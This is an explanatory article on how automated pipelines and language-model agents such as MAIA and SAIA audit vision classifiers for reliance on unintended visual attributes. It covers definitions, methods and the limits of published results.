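# Automated audits of vision models: how agents test which visual attributes a classifier relies on

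## What does it mean for a vision model to rely on an attribute it should not need?

A vision model is a computer program, trained on large collections of images, that recognises things in pictures, such as animals, tumours or pedestrians. It may recognise a thing partly by something else, such as a cow by the grass under it. Researchers audit trained models to find these dependencies, and they have begun to use agents, which are language models that write and run their own experiments through a fixed set of tools and read the results. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues, 2025) presents one such agent, SAIA, which builds on an earlier one called MAIA (2024). These agents look for a precisely defined kind of dependency that is narrower than the everyday meaning of "bias".

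### Images in, scores out

An audit treats the trained model under examination, called the subject model, as a function $f$ that takes an image and returns a score for a target concept such as "vase" or "pedestrian". A classifier scores the whole image, while a detector also returns the position of each object it finds. The auditor only needs to run images through the model and doesn't need access to its inner workings.

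CLIP and YOLO, two widely used models, both fit this description. CLIP measures how well an image matches a piece of text, so a user can get a score for "scientist" by comparing a photograph with the phrase "A picture of a scientist". YOLO finds objects in images, and its score is its confidence that a given object is there. The two scales are very different. All the average CLIP scores that Li and colleagues list fall between 0.16 and 0.27, so a drop of 0.05 is large for CLIP but might be unremarkable for another model.

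### What a good test result can hide

Developers usually split their images at random into training and test sets. This guards against a model that has merely memorised its training images, but not against one that relies on a regularity running through the whole collection, because that regularity appears in both sets.

In a toy example from *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a small network to tell stars from moons. Stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left of the picture, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures of the same kind, but when the researchers broke the link between shape and position, it did no better than random guessing because it had learned the positions. The first test could not have revealed this, since a rule based on shape would also have passed it, as would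 one based on counting white pixels, because the moons were smaller.

The same thing happens with photographs. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations*, cite models that recognised horses by a copyright tag in the corner, wolves by snow, and pneumonia by markers that hospitals leave on X-rays. They add that validation images often contain the same patterns, so developers who use them to choose between models can pick the wrong one.

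In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) put a translucent watermark on 80% of their dog photographs and 20% of their cat photographs, then trained networks to tell the animals apart. They measured AUROC, the chance that a network ranks a random dog photograph as more dog-like than a random cat photograph. These networks reached 0.92 on test images with the same imbalance. Networks trained without the imbalance reached 0.89 and 0.90 on their own test sets, so a developer comparing these scores would have picked the networks that relied on the watermark. But those networks dropped to 0.79 on images where the watermark was equally common on cats and dogs.

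These cues can be properties of the object itself (colour, pose), of its surroundings, or of the people in the picture. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) collects everyday examples from models that answer questions about images, including one where a model mislabels a person walking with ski poles as skiing. Collecting more data may not fix this, because cows usually stand on grass, and most photographs in a larger collection would show them there too.

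### The definition of reliance

An attribute is a visual property that can be present or absent while the target concept stays in the image. The subject model's reliance on the attribute is its average score with the attribute minus its average score without it, with the target concept present and everything else held fixed:

$$\text{reliance}(a) = \mathbb{E}\,[\,f(I) \mid do(a=1),\ t=1\,] \;-\; \mathbb{E}\,[\,f(I) \mid do(a=0),\ t=1\,]$$

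Here $I$ is an image, $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over many images, and $t=1$ means that the target concept is present. The notation $do(a=1)$ means that somebody put the attribute in the image, rather than finding images that already had it. Apart from the condition on $t$, this is the "Causal Concept Effect" that Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019) defined in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*. Statisticians call the same quantity the average treatment effect.

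In this example, an auditor tests whether a vase detector relies on flowers. The auditor has two versions of each of four vase photographs, one with flowers and one without. The scores below are invented.

| Photograph | With flowers | Without flowers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vase on a table | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Vase on a shelf | 0.85 | 0.55 | 0.30 |
| Vase in a museum | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
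| Vase on a windowsill | 0.95 | 0.55 | 0.40 |
| Average | 0.875 | 0.600 | 0.275 |

The detector's reliance on flowers is 0.275. If it reports a vase whenever the score exceeds 0.5, it finds the vase in all eight pictures. Reliance can therefore be large while accuracy on the same images is perfect. The detector makes errors on later images, where a dim or half-hidden vase scores lower and there are no flowers to raise the score.

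A test of whether a model relies on an attribute should keep the target concept in the image. *Evaluating Contextual Bias in CNN Image Classification* (2026) tested plant and crop classifiers on image patches that showed almost nothing but background, and the classifiers beat chance on six of eight datasets. The background therefore carries information that these models can use. But the test does not measure how much the score would change if only the background changed while the plant stayed in view. A model might use the background only when it has no better information.

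An average can also hide effects in individual images. If flowers raised the vase score by 0.3 in kitchens and lowered it by 0.3 in museums, the average reliance over an even mix of the two would be zero. *Locally Explaining Prediction Behavior via Gradual Interventions and Measuring Property Gradients* (2025) gives the example of a drug whose benefit disappears at extreme doses, so that a trial across all doses finds little or no effect. The paper argues for measuring the response image by image.

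The condition "everything else held fixed" can be hard to meet. Goyal and colleagues assume that one can change a single concept and leave the others alone, but they note that this fails when concepts exclude one another. For example, one cannot add a beach to a kitchen scene without removing the kitchen. For a classifier of doctors, they describe the ideal test of reliance on sex as replacing every male doctor with a female doctor in the same clothes and position, and they call this a difficult task.

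### Intervening and observing

The easier method is to collect existing photographs, sort them by attribute and compare the model's scores. This comparison is observational, so it mixes the effect of the attribute with the effects of whatever tends to accompany it. For example, vases with flowers may also be better lit and nearer the centre of the frame.

Balakrishnan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Towards causal benchmarking of bias in face analysis algorithms*, ran both kinds of test on two classifiers that label faces as male or female. For the observational test they used portraits of members of parliament from African and Scandinavian countries, and the errors pointed to gender and skin colour. But in those portraits hair length goes with skin colour: almost none of the light-skinned women have short hair. For the experimental test they generated sets of eight matching faces that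 differed only in skin tone, hair length and gender. Now skin tone had no consistent effect, and the errors followed gender, hair length, age and facial hair. (They measured changes in the error rate and not in the score, but the logic is the same.)

Their work also shows how hard it is to change one attribute without changing others. In their first attempts, shortening the hair also made the faces look more masculine. They corrected the method but still had people rate every generated face on attributes such as age, makeup and smiling to catch any other changes.

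Agents intervene with two kinds of tool. A text-to-image model generates a picture from a written description. An image-editing model alters an existing picture according to an instruction, such as "make it night". Editing yields pairs like those in the table. Two pictures generated from different descriptions differ in many ways besides the attribute, so the auditor has to average over many of them. The agent runs on a multimodal language model, which accepts images as well as text, so it can inspect the pictures it requests.

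### Correlations, error rates and heatmaps

A correlation in the training data can lead a model to rely on an attribute, but it does not always do so. Goyal and colleagues trained a network to tell horizontal bars from vertical ones in images where 90% of the horizontal bars were red and 90% of the vertical bars were green. With enough training data, the network learned to ignore colour. Changing a bar's colour did not change the prediction, so the network's reliance on colour was zero. TCAV, an explanation method that depends on correlations, still gave colour a score of 1.0. *"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (2026) also reports concepts that often appear together with one of a standard image classifier's classes but that the classifier does not use.

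A model's internal features can encode an attribute that does not drive its output. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025) used a simple probe to predict a sensitive attribute from the internal features of a face model. The probe reached an AUROC of 0.98 when the model had been trained on heavily skewed data and 0.97 when it had been trained on balanced data, although the balanced model did substantially better on the group it served worst.

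A classifier may make more errors on a subgroup for reasons other than the attribute that defines the group. Muthukumar, Pedapati and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding Unequal Gender Classification Accuracy from Face Images*, studied an IBM service that classified gender correctly for 98.5% of light-skinned women and 82.5% of dark-skinned women. They used two methods to lighten the skin in photographs of 212 dark-skinned women, leaving the rest of the face unchanged. Only 5 women went from wrongly to correctly classified with one method, and 9 with the other. One of the methods shifted the average score slightly, by between 0.003 and 0.071, so the service may have relied a little on skin tone, but far too little to explain a gap of 16 percentage points.

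The cause of the gap is less clear. Of 33 misclassified dark-skinned women, 29 had short hair, which fits the result of Balakrishnan and colleagues. Muthukumar and colleagues rejected hair as the cause because the gap persisted in classifiers given only faces cropped to exclude hair. But those classifiers were different from the IBM service, and even if a gap can arise without hair, a model may still use hair when it is visible.

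*Do Counterfactually Fair Image Classifiers Satisfy Group Fairness?* (2026) shows that a classifier can give the same answer when only the sensitive attribute changes and still perform unequally across groups, because another attribute correlates with the sensitive one. According to *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (2025), even the best possible predictor can perform differently on two groups whose data differ.

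Explanation maps, or heatmaps, colour each pixel by its supposed importance to the model's answer. Clark and colleagues tested five methods of producing them on their watermarked images of cats and dogs. Some of their networks had trained on images where the watermark was equally common on both animals, so it carried no information. These networks had an AUROC between 0.886 and 0.892 whether the watermark appeared mostly on dogs, on half the test images of each animal, or on none. The maps still gave the watermark roughly twice the average importance, much as they did for the networks that had learned the shortcut. Whether a network had trained on informative or uninformative watermarks explained no more than 3% of the variation in importance. A plain edge-detection filter, which involves no trained model, produced similar pictures. AUROC depends only on how a network ranks images, so it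 would not detect a watermark that raised every score by the same amount. The experiment therefore establishes only that these networks did not use the watermark to separate dogs from cats.

### When is a reliance unintended?

A model's reliance on an attribute is unintended when its users or makers did not want it to use that attribute. This is a judgement about purposes, so the formula alone cannot determine it. Geirhos and colleagues concede that the intended rule is "in the eye of the beholder". Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, examined how 287 papers justify calling a correlation "spurious". Only 12 used a causal definition. The others judged a correlation by whether it holds on new data (126 papers), is relevant to the task (104), does harm (80) or is one that a human would use (53), and some papers used several of these criteria.

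The reasons can conflict, as with SAIA's finding that CLIP relies on classroom backgrounds to recognise teachers. A classroom is real evidence that someone teaches. Nothing in a face shows it, and a person sorting photographs would look for blackboards too. Whether the reliance is a problem depends on how the model is used. It would help an editor searching a picture archive for teachers find roughly the right pictures. But if a school used the same model to check whether an adult on camera was a member of staff, any adult in a classroom would receive a higher score, including an intruder. If a ministry used it to estimate from photographs which schools had a teacher present, it would underestimate teacher presence at schools that hold lessons outdoors, which might well be the poorest.

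A model may also be wrong to rely on a correlation that holds in the real world. Bell and Wang point out that most nurses are women and most chief executives of large American companies are men, but an image generator that reproduces these patterns can still deserve criticism for reinforcing stereotypes.

An auditor's surprise does not determine whether a reliance is a problem, because it depends on what the auditor expected. Li and colleagues were surprised that YOLOv8 favours cyclists seen from behind or at an angle. Carmakers would certainly want to know this, because cyclists cross from the side at junctions, but it hardly matters for a fixed camera that counts cyclists from behind. A detector that scores aprons higher on women would surprise few people, but few makers would want it. SAIA's agent looks for "biases", which its instructions define as features that raise or lower the score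 while the target concept is still present, so the term means the same as reliance. Li and colleagues leave it to the people who use a model to decide whether a dependency is harmful.

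## What can be found without an agent that designs its own experiments?

Most automated audits of vision models follow a fixed pipeline, a series of programs that always run in the same order. A pipeline may include a captioning model (which describes an image in words), a language model and an image editor, but its results never change which test it runs next. Agents such as MAIA and SAIA differ mainly in that they use earlier results to choose the next test.

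Pipelines get their hypotheses from the subject model's errors, a language model's general knowledge, captions of a set of images, or the subject model's internal features. Some alter images to test a hypothesis, but most only sort existing images.

### Early designs

Kim, Mo and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering and Mitigating Visual Biases through Keyword Explanation*, presented Bias-to-Text, which starts from errors and therefore needs labelled images. For each class, it captions the images that the classifier gets wrong and extracts the words that recur in the captions. It then uses CLIP to check whether a word $a$ fits the wrongly classified images better than the correctly classified ones:

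$$s(a) = \text{sim}(a, D_{\text{wrong}}) - \text{sim}(a, D_{\text{correct}})$$

Here $\text{sim}$ is the average similarity between the word and a set of images. One test used Waterbirds, a dataset of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds, in which most training waterbirds appear on water. Among waterbirds, "bamboo" scored 2.85 and "bird" scored about zero, because "bird" fits every image equally well. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, the method produced the keyword "flower" for ants that CLIP had classified as bees.

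The keywords describe the images the model misclassifies, so they tend to name the opposite of what it relies on. Kim and colleagues note this for a hair-colour classifier, where the keyword for the blond class is "man" because the classifier associates blond hair with women.

*Adaptive Testing of Computer Vision Models* (Gao, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) describes AdaVision, a program in which a person steers the search. The user types a topic such as "stop sign", and the program retrieves matching pictures from a collection of five billion. The user marks the subject model's answers as right or wrong, and the next retrieval favours pictures that resemble the failures. The language model GPT-3 suggests further topics, and the user chooses among them.

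A large ImageNet classifier failed on 28% of new pictures matching topics that users had found, compared with 7 to 9% for topics from Domino, an automatic method that clusters a model's errors and captions each cluster. One automatic caption, "a woman sitting on a chair holding a broom", makes sense as a description, but the classifier failed on only 10% of new pictures that matched it, so the caption probably left out the cause of the errors.

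*LANCE* (Prabhu, Yenamandra and colleagues, 2023) tests a classifier by altering the images themselves. A program captions a test image, and a language model rewrites one element of the caption: the subject, another object, the background, an adjective or the medium (such as photograph to painting). An image editor changes the picture to match, and the program compares the classifier's accuracy on the original and edited images. On 15 ImageNet classes, the accuracy of ResNet-50, a widely used classifier, fell from 79.9% to 74.0%. Its accuracy did not fall on pictures that went through the editor with their captions unchanged. Changes of background had the largest effect. In one example, ResNet-50 stopped recognising a dog sled when schnauzers replaced the huskies.

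Some of the drop in accuracy may not be due to reliance on the edited attributes. Human raters judged the original label still plausible for 95% of a sample of 50 edited images. If the other 5% no longer showed the right object, that alone could lower ResNet-50's accuracy by about four points.

### Hypotheses from a language model

Bias-to-Text and LANCE both need labelled test images, which someone who has just downloaded a model may not have. In 2025 Guimard, D’Incà and colleagues, in *CLASSIFIER-TO-BIAS*, presented a pipeline that needs only the model and a written description of its task. It works as follows:

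1. A language model (Llama 3.1 8B) lists attributes that might affect each class, with their possible values. For birdhouses, one attribute is shape, and its values are rectangular, cylindrical and spherical.
2. The language model writes a caption for each value, such as "A photo of a spherical birdhouse".
3. A search program retrieves 20 images per caption, either from a collection of 12 million web images or through the search engine Bing.
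4. The subject model classifies the images, and the pipeline treats the captions as the correct labels.

The score for each value is the subject model's accuracy on images with that value minus its average accuracy on the other values of the same attribute. One ImageNet classifier did better on rectangular birdhouses than on spherical ones.

Guimard and colleagues tested the pipeline on two datasets in which people had already labelled many attributes. CelebA contains celebrity faces, and ImageNet-X adds labels for 16 factors to ImageNet photographs. The researchers counted a dependency as real if the attribute changed the subject model's accuracy by more than 0.05. The table gives the percentage of real dependencies that each method reported in the right direction, reported in the wrong direction or missed. The ImageNet-X rows are for ResNet-50.

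| Dataset | Method | Right direction | Wrong direction | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | Bias-to-Text | 4.5 | 3.1 | 92.3 |
| CelebA | Classifier-to-Bias, Bing | 12.3 | 6.9 | 80.8 |
| ImageNet-X | Bias-to-Text | 2.4 | 2.2 | 95.4 |
| ImageNet-X | Classifier-to-Bias, Bing | 7.8 | 8.5 | 83.7 |
| ImageNet-X | Classifier-to-Bias, web collection | 11.2 | 11.3 | 77.5 |

Classifier-to-Bias found more biases than Bias-to-Text, without using any labels. But on ImageNet-X it got the direction of a bias wrong as often as right, so a user could not tell whether a model did better or worse on a given kind of image. Guimard and colleagues blame noisy retrieval and the open-ended list of proposals. In a separate check with CelebA, just over 40% of CLIP's top results had the requested combination of attributes. The small samples probably matter too, because with 20 images per caption, a single image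 changes the accuracy by 0.05, which equals the threshold.

The share of misses is high partly because the scoring relied on a program to match the pipeline's wording to the dataset's labels. Some dependencies that matched no label may also have been real.

### Error slices

A related line of research looks for error slices. An error slice is a group of images that share a describable property and on which a model makes unusually many errors. If $\ell$ is the error and $S$ is the group, then $S$ is an error slice when

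$$\mathbb{E}[\ell \mid S] - \mathbb{E}[\ell] > \tau$$

for some chosen threshold $\tau$. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *GH-ESD*, apply the idea to single objects within images, such as one bicycle that a detector missed in a busy street.

The pipeline uses a language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, to generate hypotheses about conditions that might cause errors, such as "bicycle at night". The model bases these on a description of the task and on properties that recur in captions of regions in the test images. The pipeline then asks a second model, which accepts images, whether each object fits a hypothesis. It uses the relative strength of "yes" and "no" in that model's output as a match score between 0 and 1.

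The last step checks whether errors become more common as the match score rises. The pipeline sorts the objects that score above 0.5, slides a window along the list, and fits a line to the errors in each window. It keeps the hypothesis if the steepest line has a slope above 0.2. This test is lenient because a long list will often contain a steep stretch by chance. A stricter version, based on rank correlation and statistical significance, did about equally well, so the results don't seem to depend on the leniency. The check rejected the hypothesis that a detector fails on very distant cars, because the errors showed no consistent trend.

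Zhang and colleagues also built a benchmark. Three experts studied the errors of several models and defined 21 slices for detection and 21 for segmentation (the task of outlining objects). Annotators spent 1,500 hours matching objects to these slices. On average, 73% of the ten objects that the pipeline ranked highest for each detection slice belonged to it, compared with 63% for HiBug2, an earlier method that searches combinations of tags. The pipeline proposed 102 slices, which covered 90% of the known slices, and 74% of its proposals matched a known slice. HiBug2 proposed 3,666 slices, of which 36% matched.

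The benchmark is easier than a real audit. It replaces every prediction outside the known slices with the correct answer, so the pipeline never has to separate systematic errors from random ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro also judged whether a proposed slice matched a known one, although it had written the pipeline's hypotheses.

Most of the pipeline's success came from the language model's general knowledge. Hypotheses from general knowledge alone reached 62%, compared with 21% for those from captions alone. This suggests that the pipeline works best on failures that one could have guessed. In the segmentation test, the only slice with a score of zero was surfboards on land, which models miss because surfboards usually appear with water. An auditor would most want to find this kind of dependence on context.

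A discovered slice can still help repair a model. After finding that a detector missed bicycles partly hidden by a person, Zhang and colleagues retrained it with more weight on such images. Its average precision on bicycles rose from 27.2 to 33.6, compared with 28.6 after ordinary retraining. But the weighted run also used a learning rate five times as high, so the gain may not be due entirely to the slice.

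Scores for these methods also depend heavily on the test data. Zhang and colleagues list a perfect score for Domino on Waterbirds, but Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *CB-SLICE*, measured 53% for an ordinary network. They took their validation images from the training set, where waterbirds on land are rare. The official validation set doesn't have this imbalance. The subject models and settings also differed, but an auditor who holds back part of the training data has the harder task.

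An error slice does not necessarily indicate a reliance. A detector may miss half-hidden bicycles, for example, simply because they are hard to see. A reliance can also exist without an error slice, as with the vase detector in the earlier table, which relies on flowers but makes no errors on those images.

### Associations in a ranking

Parent, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *SPELUNKA*, look at rankings, so they need neither errors nor labels. Their method is for models like CLIP. A captioning model describes up to 2,000 images of one kind, such as faces. A language model extracts "entities" from the captions, such as "smiling" or "black shirt", and a clustering step merges synonyms. The subject model then ranks the images for a query such as "person". For each entity $e$, the method compares its share of the top-ranked images with its share of the whole set:

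$$\Delta(e) = p_{\text{top}}(e) - p_{\text{all}}(e)$$

The method reports an entity if the difference is at least 0.05 and remains clearly above or below zero when the researchers resample the images. For the query "person", the share of smiling faces was 12 percentage points higher in the top results of one model, AIMv2, than in the whole set, and the share of Asian women was 19 points higher.

The captions may be wrong, and Parent and colleagues prove that certain errors do no harm. Suppose the captioning model mentions flowers in a fraction $\alpha$ of the images that contain them and in a fraction $\beta$ of those that don't. The expected difference is then

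$$\Delta_{\text{observed}} = (\alpha - \beta)\,\Delta_{\text{true}}$$

If $\alpha$ is larger than $\beta$, the effect appears in the correct direction but looks smaller than it is. With $\alpha = 0.8$ and $\beta = 0.05$, a true difference of 0.20 would appear as 0.15.

The proof assumes that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are the same in the top-ranked images as in the whole set. This assumption could easily fail, because clear, well-lit pictures may both rank higher and get fuller captions. Suppose flowers appear in 40% of the top-ranked images and 40% of the whole set, but captions mention them in 90% of the top-ranked images that contain them and only 60% of all images that do. With $\beta = 0.05$, the method would report a difference of 0.12 where none exists. The researchers got similar results with three captioning models, which is reassuring, but all three might write fuller captions for clearer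 pictures.

They then repeated the analysis on a second collection of faces. Of 15 associations from the first collection, 14 had the same direction in the second, though some almost vanished ("shirt" fell from 0.061 to 0.004). The associations are therefore less likely to be accidents of one dataset, but the entities may still not cause the higher scores. For example, smiling people may face the camera more often in both collections, and facing the camera could be what raises the score.

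In another test, a simple classifier used 16 entities to predict which images would rank in the top 5%, with an average AUROC of 0.93. Its inputs were the images' similarities to the entity words, and the ranking was itself based on the images' similarity to a query. The entities may therefore predict the ranking well without affecting it.

### Reading the model's internals

The methods described so far need only images and the subject model's outputs. *Concept circuits*, from *"World Knowledge" in the Weights*, also need the model's weights and its activations, the intermediate values it computes for each image. Someone who can only send images to a commercial model therefore cannot use this method. The method is designed for vision transformers, a common type of image model that processes a picture as a grid of patches.

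The researchers train a second network, called a cross-layer transcoder, to reproduce part of the subject model's computation using features, only a few of which are active at a time. A person works out what each feature stands for by looking at the images that activate it most. The transcoder's weights show how strongly one feature feeds into another, and the graph of these connections is the concept circuit.

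To find suspicious dependencies automatically, the method searches for features that connect strongly to a class but rarely occur in images of it. In a model trained on ImageNet, it flagged graffiti as a suspicious feature for the freight car class and bird feeders for the hummingbird class. Earlier research had reported both dependencies.

The researchers tested the circuits by replacing each class's ten most strongly connected features with their average values. Across 50 classes, CLIP's accuracy fell from 0.60 to 0.22, while doing the same to random features did not lower it. In a test on Waterbirds, they switched off features that appeared in the circuits for only one of the two backgrounds. Accuracy on waterbirds over land rose from 0.48 to 0.71, and accuracy on landbirds over land fell from 0.98 to 0.95. Both tests change the model rather than the image, and they are good evidence that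 the selected features affect its answers. The circuits are incomplete because the transcoder only indirectly captures the model's attention layers, which combine information from different patches.

Konforti and colleagues get a view of the internals by using a different kind of model, called a concept bottleneck model. It first predicts named concepts, such as "medium size" or "lake", and then predicts the class from them. This makes it easier to trace an error to a wrong concept, but somebody has to supply the concept labels and train the special model.

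### A vase detector that relies on flowers

Suppose an auditor examines the vase detector from the earlier example without knowing that flowers raise its score.

Bias-to-Text would find nothing in the original eight photographs, because the detector recognises every vase. In a larger test set with dim or half-hidden vases, the detector would miss some that have no flowers. Captions for those photographs might be "a vase on a shelf" or "a vase in a museum", so the keywords would be "shelf" and "museum". "Flowers" would not appear, since captions rarely mention what is absent. The auditor might well conclude that the detector has trouble with museums and overlook its reliance on flowers.

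SPELUNKA also relies on captions, but it would probably name the right attribute, because flowers would be more common near the top if the auditor ranked a large set of vase photographs by the detector's score. This comparison is observational, so the auditor could not tell whether the flowers themselves raised the score.

LANCE could test the effect directly. It might start from a photograph with the caption "a vase of roses on a table", change "roses" to "branches", and edit the picture to match. If the edit left the vase unchanged and the score fell from 0.90 to 0.60, the auditor would have a measurement close to the definition of reliance. But the language model might change "roses" to "tulips", which would leave flowers in the picture and the score about the same. LANCE also summarises changes in confidence without their sign, so the auditor would have to look at the individual pairs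 to see that flowers raise the score. Accuracy would not change, because the detector would still recognise the vase.

If the detector were a vision transformer and the auditor had its weights, a concept circuit might contain a feature for petals with a strong connection to "vase". But the automatic rule would miss it, because it flags features that rarely occur with the class, and flowers are common in photographs of vases. The method labels features that are both common and strongly connected "causal concepts", so it would list petals as legitimate evidence for a vase. The auditor could switch off the petal feature and measure how much the score fell, but would first have to suspect that the detector relied on petals.

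### Where a fixed pipeline works well and where it stops

Fixed pipelines take little compute. Kim and colleagues needed 0.13 seconds to caption an image, so one graphics card could caption ImageNet's 50,000 validation images in under two hours. In Zhang and colleagues' pipeline, a small model on one graphics card matched 1,000 images in about 10 seconds. GPT-4o took five minutes for the same task and was only slightly more precise.

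A pipeline can also put all 1,000 ImageNet classes through the same steps. The results are fairly repeatable. When Kim and colleagues tried five captioning models, all of them led to the keywords "man", "forest" and "beach", although only one led to "rainforest". Because a pipeline keeps a complete list of its tests, an auditor can also correct for the number of findings that would arise by chance, which is harder when each test depends on the result of the last.

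The main weakness is that a pipeline cannot follow up a surprising result. Classifier-to-Bias found that ResNet-50 recognises minibuses better by day than at night, and better without reflections than with them. These may be one dependency or two, since headlights and wet roads often produce reflections at night. Photographs of minibuses with reflections in daylight would help show which, but the pipeline has no step for requesting them.

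One remedy is to test combinations of attributes from the start, but the number of combinations grows quickly. In Zhang and colleagues' comparison, HiBug2 produced 183 slices with one attribute, 713 with two and 2,770 with three, and most of these slices matched no known problem.

AdaVision offers some evidence that following up failures helps. In a test on 12 topics, retrieval that moved towards earlier failures found more errors than retrieval from the topic's name alone. Gao and colleagues also had 40 people use the full system and a version without its adaptive features. Participants found nearly twice as many failures with the full system, and 12 of them found at least two failing topics with it, compared with one person using the reduced version. The reduced version also lacked topic suggestions and automatic labelling, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from following up failures.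 In both tests a person judged which answers were wrong, and in the user study people also chose which topics to pursue, so the results don't show whether a language model would make those choices as well as people do.

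## How does an agent form and test hypotheses about a model?

An agent can follow up a surprising result because a language model reads each result before writing the next test. A research group centred at MIT developed this design in three versions. The Automated Interpretability Agent (2023) tested functions that operate on text and numbers, MAIA (2024) added tools for making and editing pictures, and SAIA (2025) used the method to find which visual attributes a model relies on.

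### From text functions to pictures

In *FIND*, Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2023) gave a language model agent black-box functions, meaning functions whose code it could not see. The agent picks an input, reads the output, and repeats this until it can describe the function. The researchers generated the functions, over 2,000 in all, so they knew the correct description of each.

Some of these functions work much like the subject model in an audit. Each has a hidden concept, such as "plants and botany", and returns a score between 0 and 1 for how closely a word relates to it. "Garden" and "tree" should score high and "car" low, and the agent has to work out the concept from the scores.

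Other functions have exceptions, such as one that returns a country's capital but returns "undefined" for countries in South America. The continent has 12 of the world's roughly 195 countries, so an agent that tried five at random would have a 73% chance of missing the exception. The best agent failed to describe 48% of the functions adequately, and the descriptions tended to get the general behaviour right but miss local details. A vision audit has the same difficulty when a classifier relies on an attribute in only a few kinds of image.

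Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues (2024), in *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent*, extended the method to images with an agent called MAIA, which runs on the multimodal model GPT-4V. They mostly used MAIA to find out and describe what single neurons respond to. A neuron is a small unit inside a vision model that responds strongly to some images and weakly to others.

In an audit, the agent already knows the target concept and has to find out what else changes the score. MAIA can do this if researchers connect it to the score for a class instead of a neuron's activity. Rott Shaham and colleagues tried this on the classifier ResNet-152, instructing MAIA to look for settings in which a class received lower probabilities, or for members of the class that received higher ones. They call the experiment exploratory and say that it revealed only broad kinds of failure. SAIA's first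 stage does the same job with more detailed instructions and newer tools. Its second stage, self-evaluation, checks the conclusion on new images.

### The tools

The agent receives documentation for two Python objects. The `system` object contains the subject model and returns a score for each picture, and the `tools` object contains everything else the agent may use. The agent writes short programs with these objects, and a Python interpreter runs them.

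| Purpose | MAIA | SAIA |
|---|---|---|
| Score pictures | Returns the neuron's activity and highlights the responsible region | Returns the score and the unmarked picture |
| Fetch exemplars | 15 top-scoring ImageNet photographs | 15 top-scoring ImageNet photographs |
| Generate pictures | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | FLUX or DALL-E 3 |
| Edit pictures | InstructPix2Pix, on generated pictures | InstructDiffusion, on generated or real pictures |
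| Describe and summarise pictures | A new instance of GPT-4V | GPT-4o |
| Record results | Keeps the results that the agent logs | Shows whatever the agent displays, and keeps all variables |

An agent often gets its first ideas from exemplars, the images in a dataset with the highest scores. These are real photographs, so they can contain attributes that a language model would not have proposed. But they are observational evidence. If ImageNet has few pictures of women in ties, men will fill the top 15 exemplars whether or not a tie detector responds more strongly to ties on men.

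Generated pictures let the agent test combinations that are rare in photographs. In one experiment, MAIA compared a bow tie on a pet with a bow tie on a child. MAIA's descriptions of neurons were less accurate on average when Rott Shaham and colleagues removed either the exemplars or the generated pictures.

SAIA's agent can also edit real photographs. For example, it can take the highest-scoring exemplar and test the same scene at night or in snow. Editing produces the matched pairs needed to measure a classifier's reliance on an attribute.

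The documentation for both agents tells them to write "replace" instructions and avoid "remove". Rott Shaham and colleagues added this rule because MAIA's editor did not always follow instructions. If an agent replaces flowers with branches, however, it compares a vase of flowers with a vase of branches, not with an empty vase. If branches lowered the vase score, the agent would overestimate the model's reliance on flowers.

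An agent's recording tools determine which results it can use later. MAIA chose which results to log and could not use the rest in later experiments, so an ambiguous result could be lost. SAIA can reuse pictures and scores from earlier code, but it sees only what it displays. One example in its documentation generates five pictures from the same description, averages their scores and displays only the first picture. An agent that copied this pattern would not notice if the target concept was missing from the other four.

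### Why a separate model describes the pictures

The backbone can look at the pictures itself. Both agents can also send them to a fresh model instance that has not seen the hypotheses or earlier experiments. This instance can describe each picture separately or summarise what a group has in common.

Rott Shaham and colleagues added this step to limit confirmation bias. An agent that has just requested "a woman wearing a tie" may mistake a scarf for a tie because the request included a tie. A model that has not seen the request is less likely to make this error.

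Rott Shaham and colleagues observed that MAIA used the safeguard when earlier hypotheses had failed or when the images were complex. But confirmation bias is most harmful when a wrong hypothesis seems to be succeeding, and then the agent may never request a second look. The researchers found that MAIA still needed people to guard against confirmation bias and against conclusions from small samples.

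MAIA uses the same model as its backbone and its image describer, so a new instance of that model may repeat a perceptual mistake. SAIA uses Claude 3.5 Sonnet as its backbone and GPT-4o to describe images, which makes shared mistakes less likely.

### The loop

Li and colleagues give SAIA's agent a target concept, the documentation and a set of instructions. A typical run goes like this:

1. The agent fetches exemplars or generates some pictures, and notes what the high-scoring ones have in common.
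2. It writes a list of hypotheses.
3. It writes a block of code to test them.
4. The interpreter runs the code and adds the displayed pictures and scores to the conversation.
5. The agent analyses the results and revises its list.
6. It repeats steps 3 to 5 until it is confident, and then writes a description of the reliance and a one-sentence summary.

The language model's weights do not change during the run, so everything the agent learns about the subject model is in the conversation's text and images.

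The instructions require the agent to wait for the real scores before it interprets an experiment. This is sensible because a language model can easily invent the results and keep writing. The instructions also encourage the agent to rerun an experiment when it is unsure. But they don't set a minimum number of pictures or require a statistical test, so the agent decides when the evidence is good enough.

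### What the instructions tell the agent to look for

SAIA's instructions list four kinds of bias:

- contextual, where the score depends on the setting
- demographic, where it varies with race, gender or age
- technical, where it depends on lighting, angle, scale or image quality
- spurious, where a class correlates with an irrelevant feature.

The list is not meant to be complete, and its categories overlap. For example, a beach behind a surfboard could be both contextual and spurious. The instructions also include two sample answers, which describe a dog classifier that prefers white dogs and a surfboard classifier that prefers surfboards on a beach.

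The list probably helps the agent test attributes that the exemplars do not suggest, such as lighting, but it may also draw the agent's attention away from attributes it omits. It has no category for the object's own colour or material, although the white dogs hint at colour. The two samples also show the agent what a typical answer looks like, and many of the models that Li and colleagues built to test SAIA depend on colour or setting. The agent might do less well on an unfamiliar kind of dependency.

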